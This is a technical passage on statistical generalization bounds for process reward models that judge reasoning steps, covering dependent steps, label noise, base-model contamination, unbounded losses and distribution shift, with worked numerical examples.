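The running example uses one step from each of 10,000 solutions. Suppose the developer instead pays for labels on all ten steps of each solution, 100,000 in total. With a training error of 10% and a KL divergence of 50, setting n = 100,000 instead of 10,000 lowers the ceiling from 15.4% to 11.7% in the square-root form and from 13.5% to 11.1% in the binary-KL form.

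The lower figures are not valid because both proofs require independent examples, and steps from one solution are dependent. A reward model that misreads the problem is likely to misjudge several steps in the same solution. The PAC-Bayes proof uses independence to compute the average exponential for a fixed classifier. The Rademacher proof uses it in McDiarmid's inequality and again in swapping examples with the ghost sample.

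In an extreme case, a model fixed in advance judges all ten steps correctly in 90% of solutions and all ten wrongly in the rest. Its observed error varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about three times what it would be if the 100,000 steps were independent. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05 adds a margin of 0.39 points to the observed error. The resulting bound fails in about 10% of samples instead of at most 5%. With δ = 0.001 it fails in about 2.5% of samples, 25 times the permitted rate.

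### Counting solutions or problems

The simplest fix is to average the loss within each solution and treat that average as one example. The average lies between 0 and 1, as the theorems require, and the solutions are independent. The developer then uses n = 10,000, and the ceiling returns to 15.4%, or 13.5% in the binary-KL form. Barreto and colleagues did the same with raters in their Rademacher bound. The definition of test error is the same as in the running example.

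So ten labels per solution give the same allowance as one, though the extra labels still help in training and make the measurement of the training error more precise. If the losses of two steps in the same solution have a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 steps give about the same precision as 53,000 independent steps. A Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance of the loss as well as its range, can use some of this precision to lower the ceiling. Its main term is √(2Vb), where V is the variance of the average loss per solution and b is the right-hand side of the binary-KL form, about 0.0058. Going from one step to ten lowers V from 0.09 to 0.017 and the main term from 3.2 percentage points to 1.4, before smaller corrections.

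If the dataset contains several solutions to the same problem, the independent unit is the problem, and the average has to run over all steps of all its solutions. In their *Lessons* paper on process reward models, for example, Zhang and colleagues generated six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 problems. If the 10,000 solutions in the running example were eight attempts at each of 1,250 problems, the ceiling would rise to 25.1%, or 21.4% in the binary-KL form. Treating solutions as the independent unit would be correct only for a narrower claim about new solutions to the same 1,250 problems. With 500,000 problems, the allowance at the same divergence is below one percentage point, so dependence matters much less for very large datasets.

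Solutions also differ in length, and a developer may prefer to weight all steps equally instead of all solutions. The target is then the expected number of errors per solution divided by the expected number of steps per solution. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for this kind of ratio. Their data form one long sequence that splits into independent blocks of random length, with any dependence allowed within a block. They have time series and queues in mind, but a list of solutions to separate problems also fits, with one solution per block.

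If every solution has ten steps, their bound allows about 10.7 percentage points in the running example, twice the 5.4 points of the square-root form. It is looser because it covers random lengths. The main term depends on the sum of the squared lengths, so 5,000 solutions of five steps and 5,000 of fifteen count as about 8,000 solutions of equal length.

Banerjee and Alquier also prove that, with n observations in blocks of average length m, the worst-case error of an estimate is at least of order √(m/n). The effective sample size is then about n/m, the number of blocks. Without some assumption about how steps within a solution depend on each other, a developer therefore cannot do much better than using the number of solutions as the sample size.

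### Dependency graphs

Averaging works because the dependent steps fall into separate groups. Some training data have no such groups. For example, if a reward model learns from pairs of solutions and each solution appears in many pairs, chains of shared solutions can connect the whole dataset.

Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, handle this with a dependency graph, which has a point for each example and a line between any two that are dependent. They colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. All examples of one colour are then independent, and the usual proof applies to them. By convexity, the results for the separate colours combine into a bound for the whole sample. With m examples it is

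kl( R̂(Q)|R(Q) ) ≤ (χ*/m) [ KL(Q‖P) + ln( (m + χ*)/(δχ*) ) ],

where χ* is the fractional chromatic number. This is roughly the number of colours needed, except that an example may be split between several independent sets with weights that add up to 1. Five examples in a ring, each dependent on its two neighbours, need three colours, but their fractional chromatic number is 2.5.

With ten steps per solution, χ* is 10, because each colour covers one step from each solution. The formula for m = 100,000 then becomes the ordinary bound for 10,000 independent examples, with a slightly larger constant than Maurer's, and the ceiling is 13.7% instead of 13.5%.

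Suppose a developer compares every pair of 10,000 solutions, about 50 million pairs in all. A round-robin tournament schedule divides these pairs into 9,999 rounds of 5,000, with no solution appearing twice in a round. Each round can have its own colour, so the 50 million comparisons count as 5,000 independent ones.

The method has two weaknesses for step labels. First, χ* is at least as large as the largest group of mutually dependent examples, so one 100-step solution among the 10,000 raises it to 100 and cuts the effective sample to about 1,000. Averaging does not have this problem. Second, the theorem assumes that all examples have the same distribution, although the first step of a solution is usually easier to judge than the tenth. For solutions of equal length, shuffling the steps within each restores the assumption. Ralaivola and colleagues also extend the result to examples with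 different distributions in an appendix, and *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) proves bounds for data that are neither independent nor identically distributed. *Sharper Risk Bound for Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Graph Dependent Data* (2025) applies the same decomposition to several learning tasks at once.

### Bounds that use the order of the steps

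A different approach takes the steps in the order the language model wrote them. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones, as long as each term has mean zero given everything before it. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) uses Azuma's inequality to count every token of a text as a data point. Applying the inequality to step labels in the same way would allow n = 100,000.

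The bound also covers a different kind of error. The paper notes that its guarantee applies to contexts from the training data, with the next token drawn afresh. For a reward model, this would mean the error on new next steps after the same 100,000 prefixes (a prefix is the problem and the solution so far). A bound of this kind does not cover the error on new problems, where every prefix is new, which is the error developers want to know.

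Other bounds assume that dependence weakens as steps get further apart. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) bounds a policy's performance using the mixing time, the number of steps after which the state of a random process barely depends on where it started. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) uses a related quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap, and estimates it from the data when the process has finitely many states. Earlier bounds relied on an assumed value for such constants and were invalid if the assumption was wrong.

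These results suit data such as a robot's position, which hardly depends on where the robot was an hour ago. In a written solution, the reward model's input at step ten still contains the problem and the previous nine steps, so it is not reasonable to assume a short mixing time. A bound that uses the number of solutions as the sample size, rather than the number of steps, does not need a mixing time.

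### What a wrong label does to the bound

Wrong labels do not invalidate a bound, but the bound then limits disagreement with the labels, not actual mistakes.

Let y be the true label of a step and ỹ its label in the dataset, and let η be the probability that they differ. The model's *noisy error* is the probability that it disagrees with ỹ, and its *true error* is the probability that it disagrees with y. A verdict can be right under one label and wrong under the other only when y and ỹ differ, which happens with probability η, so the two error rates differ by at most η. This holds for every classifier, so it also holds for error rates averaged over a posterior. If 5% of labels are wrong, an upper bound of 13.5% on the noisy error gives an upper bound of 18.5% on the true error.

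With a further assumption the correction goes the other way. Suppose every label is flipped with the same probability η, whatever the step says and whatever its true label is. The model then disagrees with ỹ if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong:

noisy error = (1 − η) × true error + η × (1 − true error) = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

Solving for the true error turns the ceiling of 0.135 on the noisy error into a ceiling of (0.135 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.094 on the true error. The formula subtracts 0.05 because even a perfect model would have a noisy error of 5%.

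The formula applies to error on new steps, not to training error, because training may have fitted the wrong labels too. For a network that matches all its training labels, it would give a true training error of −5.6%, which is impossible. The developer must also avoid overestimating η, because that makes the ceiling too low. If the developer assumes 5% but only 2% of labels are wrong, the formula gives a ceiling of 9.4% when the correct one is 12.0%.

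### Why noise that depends on the step breaks the correction

The gap between 9.4% and 18.5% comes down to how the model behaves on mislabelled steps. Let a be the share of those steps on which it agrees with the wrong label. Then, for any kind of noise,

true error = noisy error − η(1 − 2a).

If the flips are unrelated to the step, the model is wrong as often on mislabelled steps as on other steps, so a equals its true error and the formula becomes the one above. The table gives the upper bound on true error for η = 0.05 and a noisy error of 13.5%.

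| Agreement with the wrong label on mislabelled steps | Ceiling on true error |
|---|---|
| Never (a = 0) | 8.5% |
| As often as the model errs elsewhere (a = 0.094) | 9.4% |
| Half the time (a = 0.5) | 13.5% |
| Always (a = 1) | 18.5% |

Training increases a. A reward model learns to reproduce labels from the text of a step, so if the text also predicts which labels are wrong, the model learns those mistakes too.

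Errors in labels from sampled continuations are predictable, because their rate depends on the difficulty of the problem, the kind of mistake in the step and the model that writes the continuations. A hard label is positive if any of the eight continuations succeeds. If the language model succeeds one time in ten from a correct step in a difficult problem, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the step gets the wrong label 43% of the time. If the model succeeds half the time, the step is mislabelled only 0.4% of the time. An incorrect step from which the model recovers one time in ten is labelled "correct" 57% of the time.

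*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) assumes a constant noise rate in its theory but acknowledges that in practice the rate depends on the step. It finds that positive labels based on very few successful continuations behave like flipped labels, because a few continuations from an incorrect step succeed by accident, for example by correcting the error later.

Only the additive rule holds under this kind of noise, because it requires only the overall share of wrong labels. A developer can improve on it by having experts relabel a random sample of held-out steps. The error measured against the original labels differs from the true error only on mislabelled steps, so the difference is easier to estimate than the true error itself. With 500 relabelled steps and η = 0.05, the standard error of the estimated difference is at most one percentage point, compared with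 about 1.5 points for a direct estimate of a true error near 12%.

### How often the labels are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had a strong language model judge the same 860,000 solutions they had already labelled by sampling continuations. They kept only the solutions for which both methods placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the total. The other roughly 60% is the share of solutions on which two fallible methods disagreed, even if they placed the first error only one step apart. If each rejected solution had two disputed steps out of ten, 12% of the step labels would be in dispute. Adding 12 points for wrong labels would raise the 13.5% ceiling to 25.5%.

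The effect on trained models is easier to measure with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score combines a model's accuracy on solutions that contain an error with its accuracy on those that don't. A reward model trained on the 860,000 solutions with continuation labels scored 40.1 on average. A model trained on the same solutions with the language model's labels scored 46.5, and one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K scored 56.5.

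The results depend strongly on problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. On grade-school problems, continuation labels gave the best result of the three sources, an F1 of 74.0. On olympiad problems, the model trained on these labels scored 19.4, compared with 50.7 for the one trained on human labels. It often made both kinds of mistake, finding the first error in only 12.7% of the faulty solutions and passing only 41.3% of the correct ones. This would be expected if continuations from correct steps fail on hard problems.

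Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared continuation labels with ProcessBench's human annotations. They used four open models to write the continuations, eight per step, and measured how often each model solved each problem from scratch. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed the first error too late were concentrated on problems the model often solved, because it could recover from the error. For the Llama model, the late labels were spread more evenly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also finds that the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations, and attributes overestimates to the model later correcting itself.

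Ding and colleagues also found that most late labels were only a few steps off. Their training method therefore uses soft labels for the two steps before the apparent error, and divides each step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole problem. This raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1, which is good evidence for the method but does not give a value of η. A bound computed on the adjusted labels would apply only to agreement with those labels.

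Filtering also limits what a certificate covers. The 40% of solutions on which two methods agree probably have cleaner labels, but a certificate computed on them covers only new solutions that would pass the same filter. Zhang and colleagues also drop all steps after the first error, so a bound on their data would not cover those steps.

Formal checkers avoid most of this noise. A counterexample from Z3 proves, without sampling, that a formal step is wrong. But when a theorem prover such as Isabelle fails to find a proof, one may still exist, so a correct step could get a negative label. Translating a problem into formal language can also introduce mistakes. If the reward model will judge ordinary prose, the difference between formal and informal steps is a larger concern.

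### The pseudo-label term in LEASE

Some methods let the reward model label its own training data. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot control, where the reward model predicts which of two stretches of movement a person would prefer. It trains the reward model on 100 labelled pairs, generates many more pairs with a learned simulation, and uses the reward model to label them. It then keeps only the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models agrees and the ensemble's average prediction is confident.

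Their Rademacher bound contains an explicit price for wrong labels:

expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4 Rad̂ + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2(N_l + N_u)) ).

Here η is an upper limit on the share of wrong pseudo-labels, Ω is the largest possible loss, Rad̂ is the complexity of the class of losses, and N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs. The term ηΩ is the additive rule for a general loss, because at most a share η of the labels is wrong and each wrong label changes the loss on one example by at most Ω. With 0–1 loss, Ω is 1 and the term is η. Like the additive rule, it holds whichever pairs are mislabelled, so it suits pseudo-labels, whose errors come from the reward model itself. *VeriBound*, discussed below, also has a term for label noise.

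The last term should contain a factor of Ω, because McDiarmid's inequality depends on how far one example can move the average loss. Selecting confident predictions keeps the loss on the pseudo-label small. Liu and colleagues suggest that it also keeps Ω small, but when a confident pseudo-label is wrong, the loss on the true label is large (4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%). Selection can therefore reduce η, but it tends to increase the Ω that multiplies it. With η = 0.05 and Ω = 4.6, their product adds 0.23 to the bound.

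The sample size N_l + N_u is the most doubtful part of the bound. The proof treats all pairs as independent draws from one distribution, but the generated pairs come from a learned simulation and a changing policy, and are then filtered. Liu and colleagues leave the filtering out of the proof on the grounds that it makes no difference. That is true for the term ηΩ if η refers to the pairs that pass the filter, but filtering does matter for the rest of the bound, which requires the selected pairs to have the same distribution as the target.

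A developer who used pseudo-labels for reasoning steps would face both problems. Generating millions of extra steps would make the last term tiny but add no new information about which steps are correct.

### A base model that has seen the sample

As with the safety judges, a certificate for a fine-tuned reward model requires a base model that was not trained on the sample. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for its bound, which centres the prior on a pretrained language model. The condition is a strong assumption for mathematical reasoning. Ding and colleagues, for example, took their problems from the training set of MATH, a public collection of competition problems from 2021. Any language model released since then may have been trained on these problems, and possibly on published solutions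 to them.

How far the certificate is weakened depends on the base model's training data. If that data included only the problems, and the solutions were sampled and labelled afterwards, the solutions are still random given the problems. The bound then holds for new solutions to the same problems, but not for new problems, and n keeps its usual value if there is one solution per problem. If the data included the labelled steps, the prior depends on the whole sample and the certificate no longer holds. In the worst case, the base model has memorised the labels, so fine-tuning barely changes its weights and the KL divergence is close to zero, even though the model may have learned nothing general.

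Whether the pretraining text contained the labels or only the steps makes little difference, because a prior that depends on the steps can be just as misleading as one that depends on the labels. The text of a step and its problem normally determines whether the step is correct, so the random part of a sample without label noise is the choice of steps.

Some leaks are small enough to correct for in the bound. Suppose a developer tries 20 clean base models, fine-tunes each on the same 10,000 steps and keeps the best. This amounts to trying 20 priors, which adds ln 20, about 3, to the KL term and raises the ceiling in the running example from 13.5% to 13.6%. No comparable correction works for leaks through pretraining, because nobody can list the base models that other versions of the sample would have produced.

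The reliable fix is to compute the bound on problems written after the base model's training data were collected. The developer can still train the prior on older, contaminated steps, as with the learned priors described earlier, because only the steps in the bound have to be new. A held-out test needs the same fix. If the base model was pretrained on the held-out problems, the classifier is not independent of them, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The held-out bound is valid on steps from new problems, no matter how contaminated the training set was.

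Verma and colleagues' bound has a related condition. It holds for example weights fixed in advance, whereas their algorithm learns the weights during training. Each training example has a weight w_i, the weights add up to 1, and an effective sample size of 1/Σw_i² replaces n. If half of 10,000 examples have three times the weight of the others, the effective size is 8,000. A developer who gives less weight to doubtful labels would have to choose the weighting rule using other data, or account for the choice in the bound, as with a choice of priors.

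### Losses without a maximum

The bounds require a loss with a known range, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. A correct step with a score of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and if the score rounds to zero, the loss is infinite. A sample of 10,000 steps will usually contain no failure of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 steps, so the average training loss cannot rule out rare but very large losses. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) lists the unbounded loss among the main obstacles to such bounds for language models, along with dependent tokens and the number of weights.

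The easiest fix is to train with cross-entropy and certify the 0–1 loss, which is valid because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior. The Brier loss, which Lamb and colleagues certified for safety judges, also works because it always lies between 0 and 1.

If the certificate must cover cross-entropy itself, the developer can keep the scores away from 0 and 1. Replacing each score r by 0.99r + 0.005 caps the loss at ln 200, about 5.3, and raises the loss on any step by at most 0.01. Dividing by 5.3 then puts the loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the average training loss after this change is 0.30. With the KL divergence and sample size of the running example, the binary-KL form gives a ceiling of 0.085 on the rescaled loss, or 0.45 on the original scale. The certificate covers a model that uses the adjusted scores. However, a ceiling on cross-entropy gives only a weak bound on the error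 rate. Every wrong verdict has a loss of at least ln 2, so an average loss of 0.45 guarantees only that the error rate is below 65%.

Barreto and colleagues cap the loss without changing the scores, which also makes the theorem valid. The bound then applies to the capped loss and does not cover any loss above the cap.

The repair for dependent steps can also make the loss unbounded again. Even with 0–1 loss, the number of errors in a solution has no maximum if solutions can be arbitrarily long. Averaging within each solution avoids this problem, but the ratio that weights all steps equally does not. Banerjee and Alquier set a length limit u in advance and treat longer blocks separately, which adds a term for the expected number of steps in blocks longer than u. That term depends on the unknown distribution of lengths and can dominate the bound when very long blocks are common. For reward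 models, the term is easy to remove because the language model that writes the solutions has a maximum output length. If u is at least the largest number of steps that fits within that length, the term is zero. But the bound also depends on u, so a very high output limit makes it looser.

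## When the test steps come from a different distribution

The Rademacher and PAC-Bayes theorems both bound the error on new steps from D, the distribution that produced the training sample. In the running example, the 13.5% bound applies to solutions by the same language model to the same kinds of problem, judged by the same standard. Developers usually want to use a reward model more widely. Let D′ be the distribution of labelled steps on which they use it, and R′(h) the error of h on D′. A bound on R′(h) needs an extra term for the distribution shift, the difference between D and D′.

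### Three kinds of change

A labelled step depends on a problem, a language model that writes the solution, and a standard for judging whether the step is correct. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

The problems change when a developer trains a reward model on school mathematics and uses it on olympiad problems or computer programs. The writer changes when a newer language model replaces the old one, or when reinforcement learning against the reward model alters the model that writes the solutions. (Best-of-K selection also changes the distribution of solutions, as a later section explains.)

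A change in the labelling standard is easier to overlook. In one example from Kamoi and colleagues, a solution rounds 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. Llama 3.1 8B scored this step 1.00 before they trained it on formally verified labels and 0.68 afterwards. Under a strict standard the rounding is a mistake, but most teachers would accept it because the final answer doesn't depend on it. The same step can therefore have the label 0 in training and 1 in use.

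### The total variation bound

For a loss between 0 and 1, write the change in error as a sum over labelled steps z = (x, y):

R′(h) − R(h) = Σ_z ( D′(z) − D(z) ) loss(h, z).

Terms with D′(z) < D(z) are at most zero because the loss is not negative. Each of the other terms is at most D′(z) − D(z) because the loss is at most 1. Hence

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + TV(D, D′),

where TV(D, D′), the *total variation distance*, is the sum of D′(z) − D(z) over all z that are more probable under D′. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of labelled steps. The inequality holds for every classifier, so it also holds on average over a posterior.

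If 95% of the steps still come from D and 5% come from a new source, the distance is at most 0.05 and the ceiling rises from 13.5% to 18.5%. When the standard is unchanged, a classifier that errs on exactly the steps that D′ makes more common attains the bound. Justifying a smaller addition therefore requires knowing something about the classifier.

D and D′ are joint distributions of step and label, and the distance between the steps alone is not enough. Suppose that 8% of steps round an intermediate result, that the training labels reject rounding and that the user accepts it. The steps have the same distribution in training and in use, so the distance between them is zero. But a reward model with no errors under the training standard has an error of 8% in use. If the user's convention were to code incorrect steps as 1, as some papers do, the same model would be wrong every time. In general,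 the joint distance is at most the distance between the steps plus the share of steps in use on which the two standards disagree. (Rahman and Alsharari define their distance over steps alone, which matters for their bound in the next section.)

The total variation bound is of little use when the sources are easy to tell apart. Suppose a short script that looks for logical symbols flags 99.9% of formal proof steps and 0.1% of steps in everyday prose. The probability of being flagged then differs by 0.998 between the two sources, so the distance is at least that large and the bound is vacuous. Even for two language models writing about the same problems, a detector that recognises each model's steps 80% of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.6. Such detection is easier because the inputs are long and contain the whole solution so far.

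### Discrepancy relative to a class

Total variation counts every difference between the sources, including differences in formatting that may not affect the reward model's verdicts. Ben-David and colleagues proposed a distance that counts only differences that classifiers in the hypothesis class H can detect. Write R(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a step from D, and R′(h, h′) for the same probability under D′. In the form given by Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, the theorem is

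R′(h) ≤ R(h) + disc_H + μ,

disc_H = sup_{h,h′ in H} | R′(h, h′) − R(h, h′) |,  μ = min_{g in H} ( R(g) + R′(g) ).

The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreement. Let g be the classifier that attains the minimum in μ. The error of h on D′ is at most R′(g) + R′(h, g). The term R′(h, g) exceeds R(h, g) by at most disc_H, and R(h, g) is at most R(h) + R(g).

The discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance between the two step distributions, and it can be much smaller. For a class that contains only "accept every step" and "reject every step", it is zero for any two sources, because these classifiers disagree on every step. However, if half the steps are wrong in both sources, μ is 1. A rich class has the opposite problem of a large discrepancy. For example, a fine-tuned language model can learn to accept everything, or to accept formal proofs and reject prose. These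 two classifiers agree on formal proofs and disagree on prose, so the discrepancy is close to 1 if one source is mostly formal proofs and the other is mostly prose.

Mansour and colleagues extended the discrepancy to other losses and proved a bound that is sometimes three times tighter:

R′(h) ≤ R′(h′*) + R(h*, h) + disc_H + R(h*, h′*),

where h* and h′* are the best classifiers in H for D and D′. Suppose one reward model is the best in the class on both distributions, with an error of 10% on each, and the discrepancy is zero. Their bound then gives 10%, whereas the bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 30% because it counts the same error three times.

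### The PAC-Bayes version

A PAC-Bayes bound already averages over a posterior Q, so Germain and colleagues replaced the worst pair of classifiers with an average pair. Let d(Q) be the probability that two classifiers drawn independently from Q disagree on a step from D, and e(Q) the probability that both are wrong. With two possible labels, the number of wrong classifiers in a pair is 1 if they disagree, 2 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Averaging and dividing by two gives

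R(Q) = ½ d(Q) + e(Q).

The same identity holds under D′, with d′(Q) and e′(Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

R′(Q) ≤ R(Q) + ½ |d′(Q) − d(Q)| + λ_Q,  λ_Q = |e′(Q) − e(Q)|.

The difference |d′(Q) − d(Q)| is the *domain disagreement*. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) notes that it is always smaller than the distance of Ben-David and colleagues. It is also much easier to compute, because it requires an average rather than a search for the worst pair. In the running example, suppose two reward models drawn from the posterior disagree on 8% of steps from the training distribution and 14% of steps from the new one. The ceiling then rises from 13.5% to 16.5%, plus λ_Q.

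According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), nobody can control or estimate λ_Q without target labels. Algorithms based on the bound therefore leave it out. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) justifies the omission by assuming that λ_Q is negligible whenever the domain disagreement is small. That assumption fails if the standard for labelling steps changes while the distribution of steps stays the same, because the disagreement is then zero no matter how many labels change.

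The bound is also uninformative for a single deployed model. If Q is a point mass, two draws from it never disagree, so the disagreement is zero on both distributions and λ_Q is |R′(h) − R(h)|. The bound then reduces to the trivial statement that the change in error is at most itself. The compression certificates described earlier all have point-mass posteriors, so this bound cannot extend them to a new distribution.

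Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, proved a different bound that keeps the disagreement on the target and multiplies a measure of source error by a ratio of the distributions. In its simplest case, D′(z) is at most W times D(z) wherever D(z) is positive, and

R′(Q) ≤ ½ d′(Q) + W e(Q) + (the probability under D′ of steps that never occur under D).

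In the example above, e(Q) is at most 13.5% − 4% = 9.5%. With W = 2 and no entirely new steps, the ceiling is 7% + 19% = 26%. This bound contains no λ_Q, but it requires a value for W.

### Importance weighting

If the ratio is known for each step, one can correct for the shift directly. As long as every labelled step that is possible under D′ is also possible under D,

R′(h) = E_{z∼D}[ w(z) loss(h, z) ],  w(z) = D′(z)/D(z).

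The average weighted loss on the old sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error on the new distribution. The sample and its labels stay the same, but the importance weights w(z) give more weight to steps that are more common in use than in the old sample.

If only the language model that writes the solutions changes, the weights can be computed. The probabilities of the problems and the labelling standard cancel, so the weight w of a solution is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The total variation distance between the two distributions of solutions is the average of max(0, 1 − w) over solutions from the old model. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in estimating this average from a sample of independent solutions. The distance between the distributions of steps drawn from those solutions is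 at most as large.

The drawback of weighting is higher variance. If no weight exceeds W, the weighted losses lie between 0 and W, and Hoeffding's allowance grows by a factor of W. For 2,000 held-out steps and W = 10, it rises from 0.027 to 0.27. With uneven weights, n examples give roughly as precise an estimate as n/E[w²] unweighted ones.

Both quantities worsen quickly as solutions get longer because a solution's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000. If the squared ratio averages 1.02 per token given the earlier tokens, E[w²] is 1.02^200, or about 52, and 10,000 solutions have an effective sample size of about 190. Developers can accept some bias to reduce the variance, either by raising every weight to a power below 1, which pulls the weights towards 1, or by adding some of D′ to the denominator,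 which caps them.

### What unlabelled steps can reveal

The table lists what a developer can learn from labelled steps from D and unlabelled steps from D′.

| Quantity | Can be estimated without test labels? |
|---|---|
| Total variation between steps | Lower limit from any detector; value if only the writer has changed and both models' probabilities are known |
| Discrepancy relative to a class | Yes, but the search for the worst pair is hard and the error of the estimate depends on the complexity of the class |
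| Domain disagreement | Yes |
| Importance weights | Yes, if only the writer has changed and both models' probabilities are known |
| μ and λ_Q | No |
| Share of steps on which the standards differ | No |

We cannot detect a change in the labelling standard from unlabelled steps, because two users who would give the same steps opposite labels supply the same unlabelled data. Any guarantee without test labels therefore requires an assumption about the labelling standard.

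A small labelled sample from the new distribution avoids the problem. With 500 independent labelled steps, the upper bound on the error is the observed error plus 5.5 percentage points, regardless of how the distributions differ or by how much. For a single trained model, this is usually better than any of the bounds above. Weighting is most useful when new labels are unavailable or when the developer wants to retrain the model for the new distribution.

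### Reward models that follow a changing policy

Importance weighting seems best suited to changes in the generating model that come from reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues train a reward model on people's comparisons of paired responses from an initial language model. They then train a policy against the reward model, and the policy's responses move away from those on which the reward model was accurate. These reward models score whole responses, but the weighting would be the same for steps.

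Their Rademacher bound without shift limits the excess risk of the trained reward model at

4 Rad_n(F) + c √( 2 ln(2/δ)/n ),

where F is the class of differences between the rewards of two responses and c is the largest possible loss. With importance weights of at most W, the weighted loss can reach Wc and changes W times as fast with the reward difference. The same proof then gives the same bound multiplied by W.

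For example, a linear head with a weight vector of length 10 on frozen features of length at most 1 gives rewards that differ by at most 20, so c is about 20. With the 278,496 training pairs that Ackermann and colleagues generated, the bound without shift is about 0.25. With W = 10 it is about 2.5, which is larger than the loss of 0.69 for a reward model that scores every response equally. The weight for a pair of responses is the product of two ratios, so realistic values of W are far larger than 10.

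Ackermann and colleagues also show that more data does not solve the problem for unweighted training. As the sample grows, unweighted training approaches the best model in the class for the old policy's responses, which in general is not the best for the new policy's. This argument assumes that the class contains no fully correct reward model, since such a model would be optimal for both policies.

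The method retrains the reward model with weights after every 100,000 training samples. It used the exact weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward network of only four hidden units. The retrained reward model was accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

For language models, a large reward model replaced human judgement. The table gives the share of responses that it scored higher than the reference responses.

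| Task and policy model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several random seeds. The improvement is consistent, but importance weighting can explain only part of it. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so most of the weights must have been nearly equal. The theorem assumes exact weights, so it does not cover these runs.

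The method also changes the reference model in the penalty that limits how far the policy moves. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain came with the new penalty, so the toy problem is better evidence for the weighting itself.

### Three error terms for the trained policy

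Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound a different quantity. They compare the policy's measured performance, according to the learned reward model, with its true expected performance. Performance here is reward minus β times the log ratio between the probabilities that the policy and a reference model give to the response. For n prompts with K responses each, and log ratios clipped to lie between −τ and τ, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

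- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) [ √( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ) + √( ln(4/δ)/(2nK) ) ];
- reward shift error: C_θ √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution;
- clipping error: β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio.

The factor C_θ is √E[w²], where the weights w compare the policy's responses with those used to train the reward model. It comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of w times the reward model's error by √E[w²] times the root mean squared error. Tang and colleagues also show that C_θ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy. There is no factor for a change in the true reward function because it is the same throughout.

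With 10,000 prompts, one response each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is about 0.06. If L is 0.10 and C_θ is 2, the reward shift error is 0.63, with rewards between 0 and 1, and more prompts would not reduce it. Even with no shift, this error is 0.32, because the bound uses the square root of L.

For the 0–1 loss of a step-level reward model, the argument gives R′(h) ≤ C_θ √R(h). Even with no shift, this turns an upper bound of 13.5% on R(h) into one of 37% on R′(h), and the result is vacuous once C_θ reaches 2.7. Subtracting the means before applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter bound, R′(h) ≤ R(h) + √( (C_θ² − 1) R(h)(1 − R(h)) ), which equals R(h) when there is no shift. For the same 13.5% and C_θ = 1.1, it gives 29% instead of 40%.

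Tang and colleagues note that developers cannot normally determine L from preference labels, because L measures distance from the true reward. L is easier to determine from step labels. If the true reward is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, L is the Brier loss, which a developer can measure or certify on accurately labelled steps.

Their PAC-Bayes version adds KL(Q‖P) to the sampling error and averages C_θ over Q. P and Q are distributions over policies, not reward models, so the theorem takes the reward model's error as given and does not show how well a reward model generalises from its training data.

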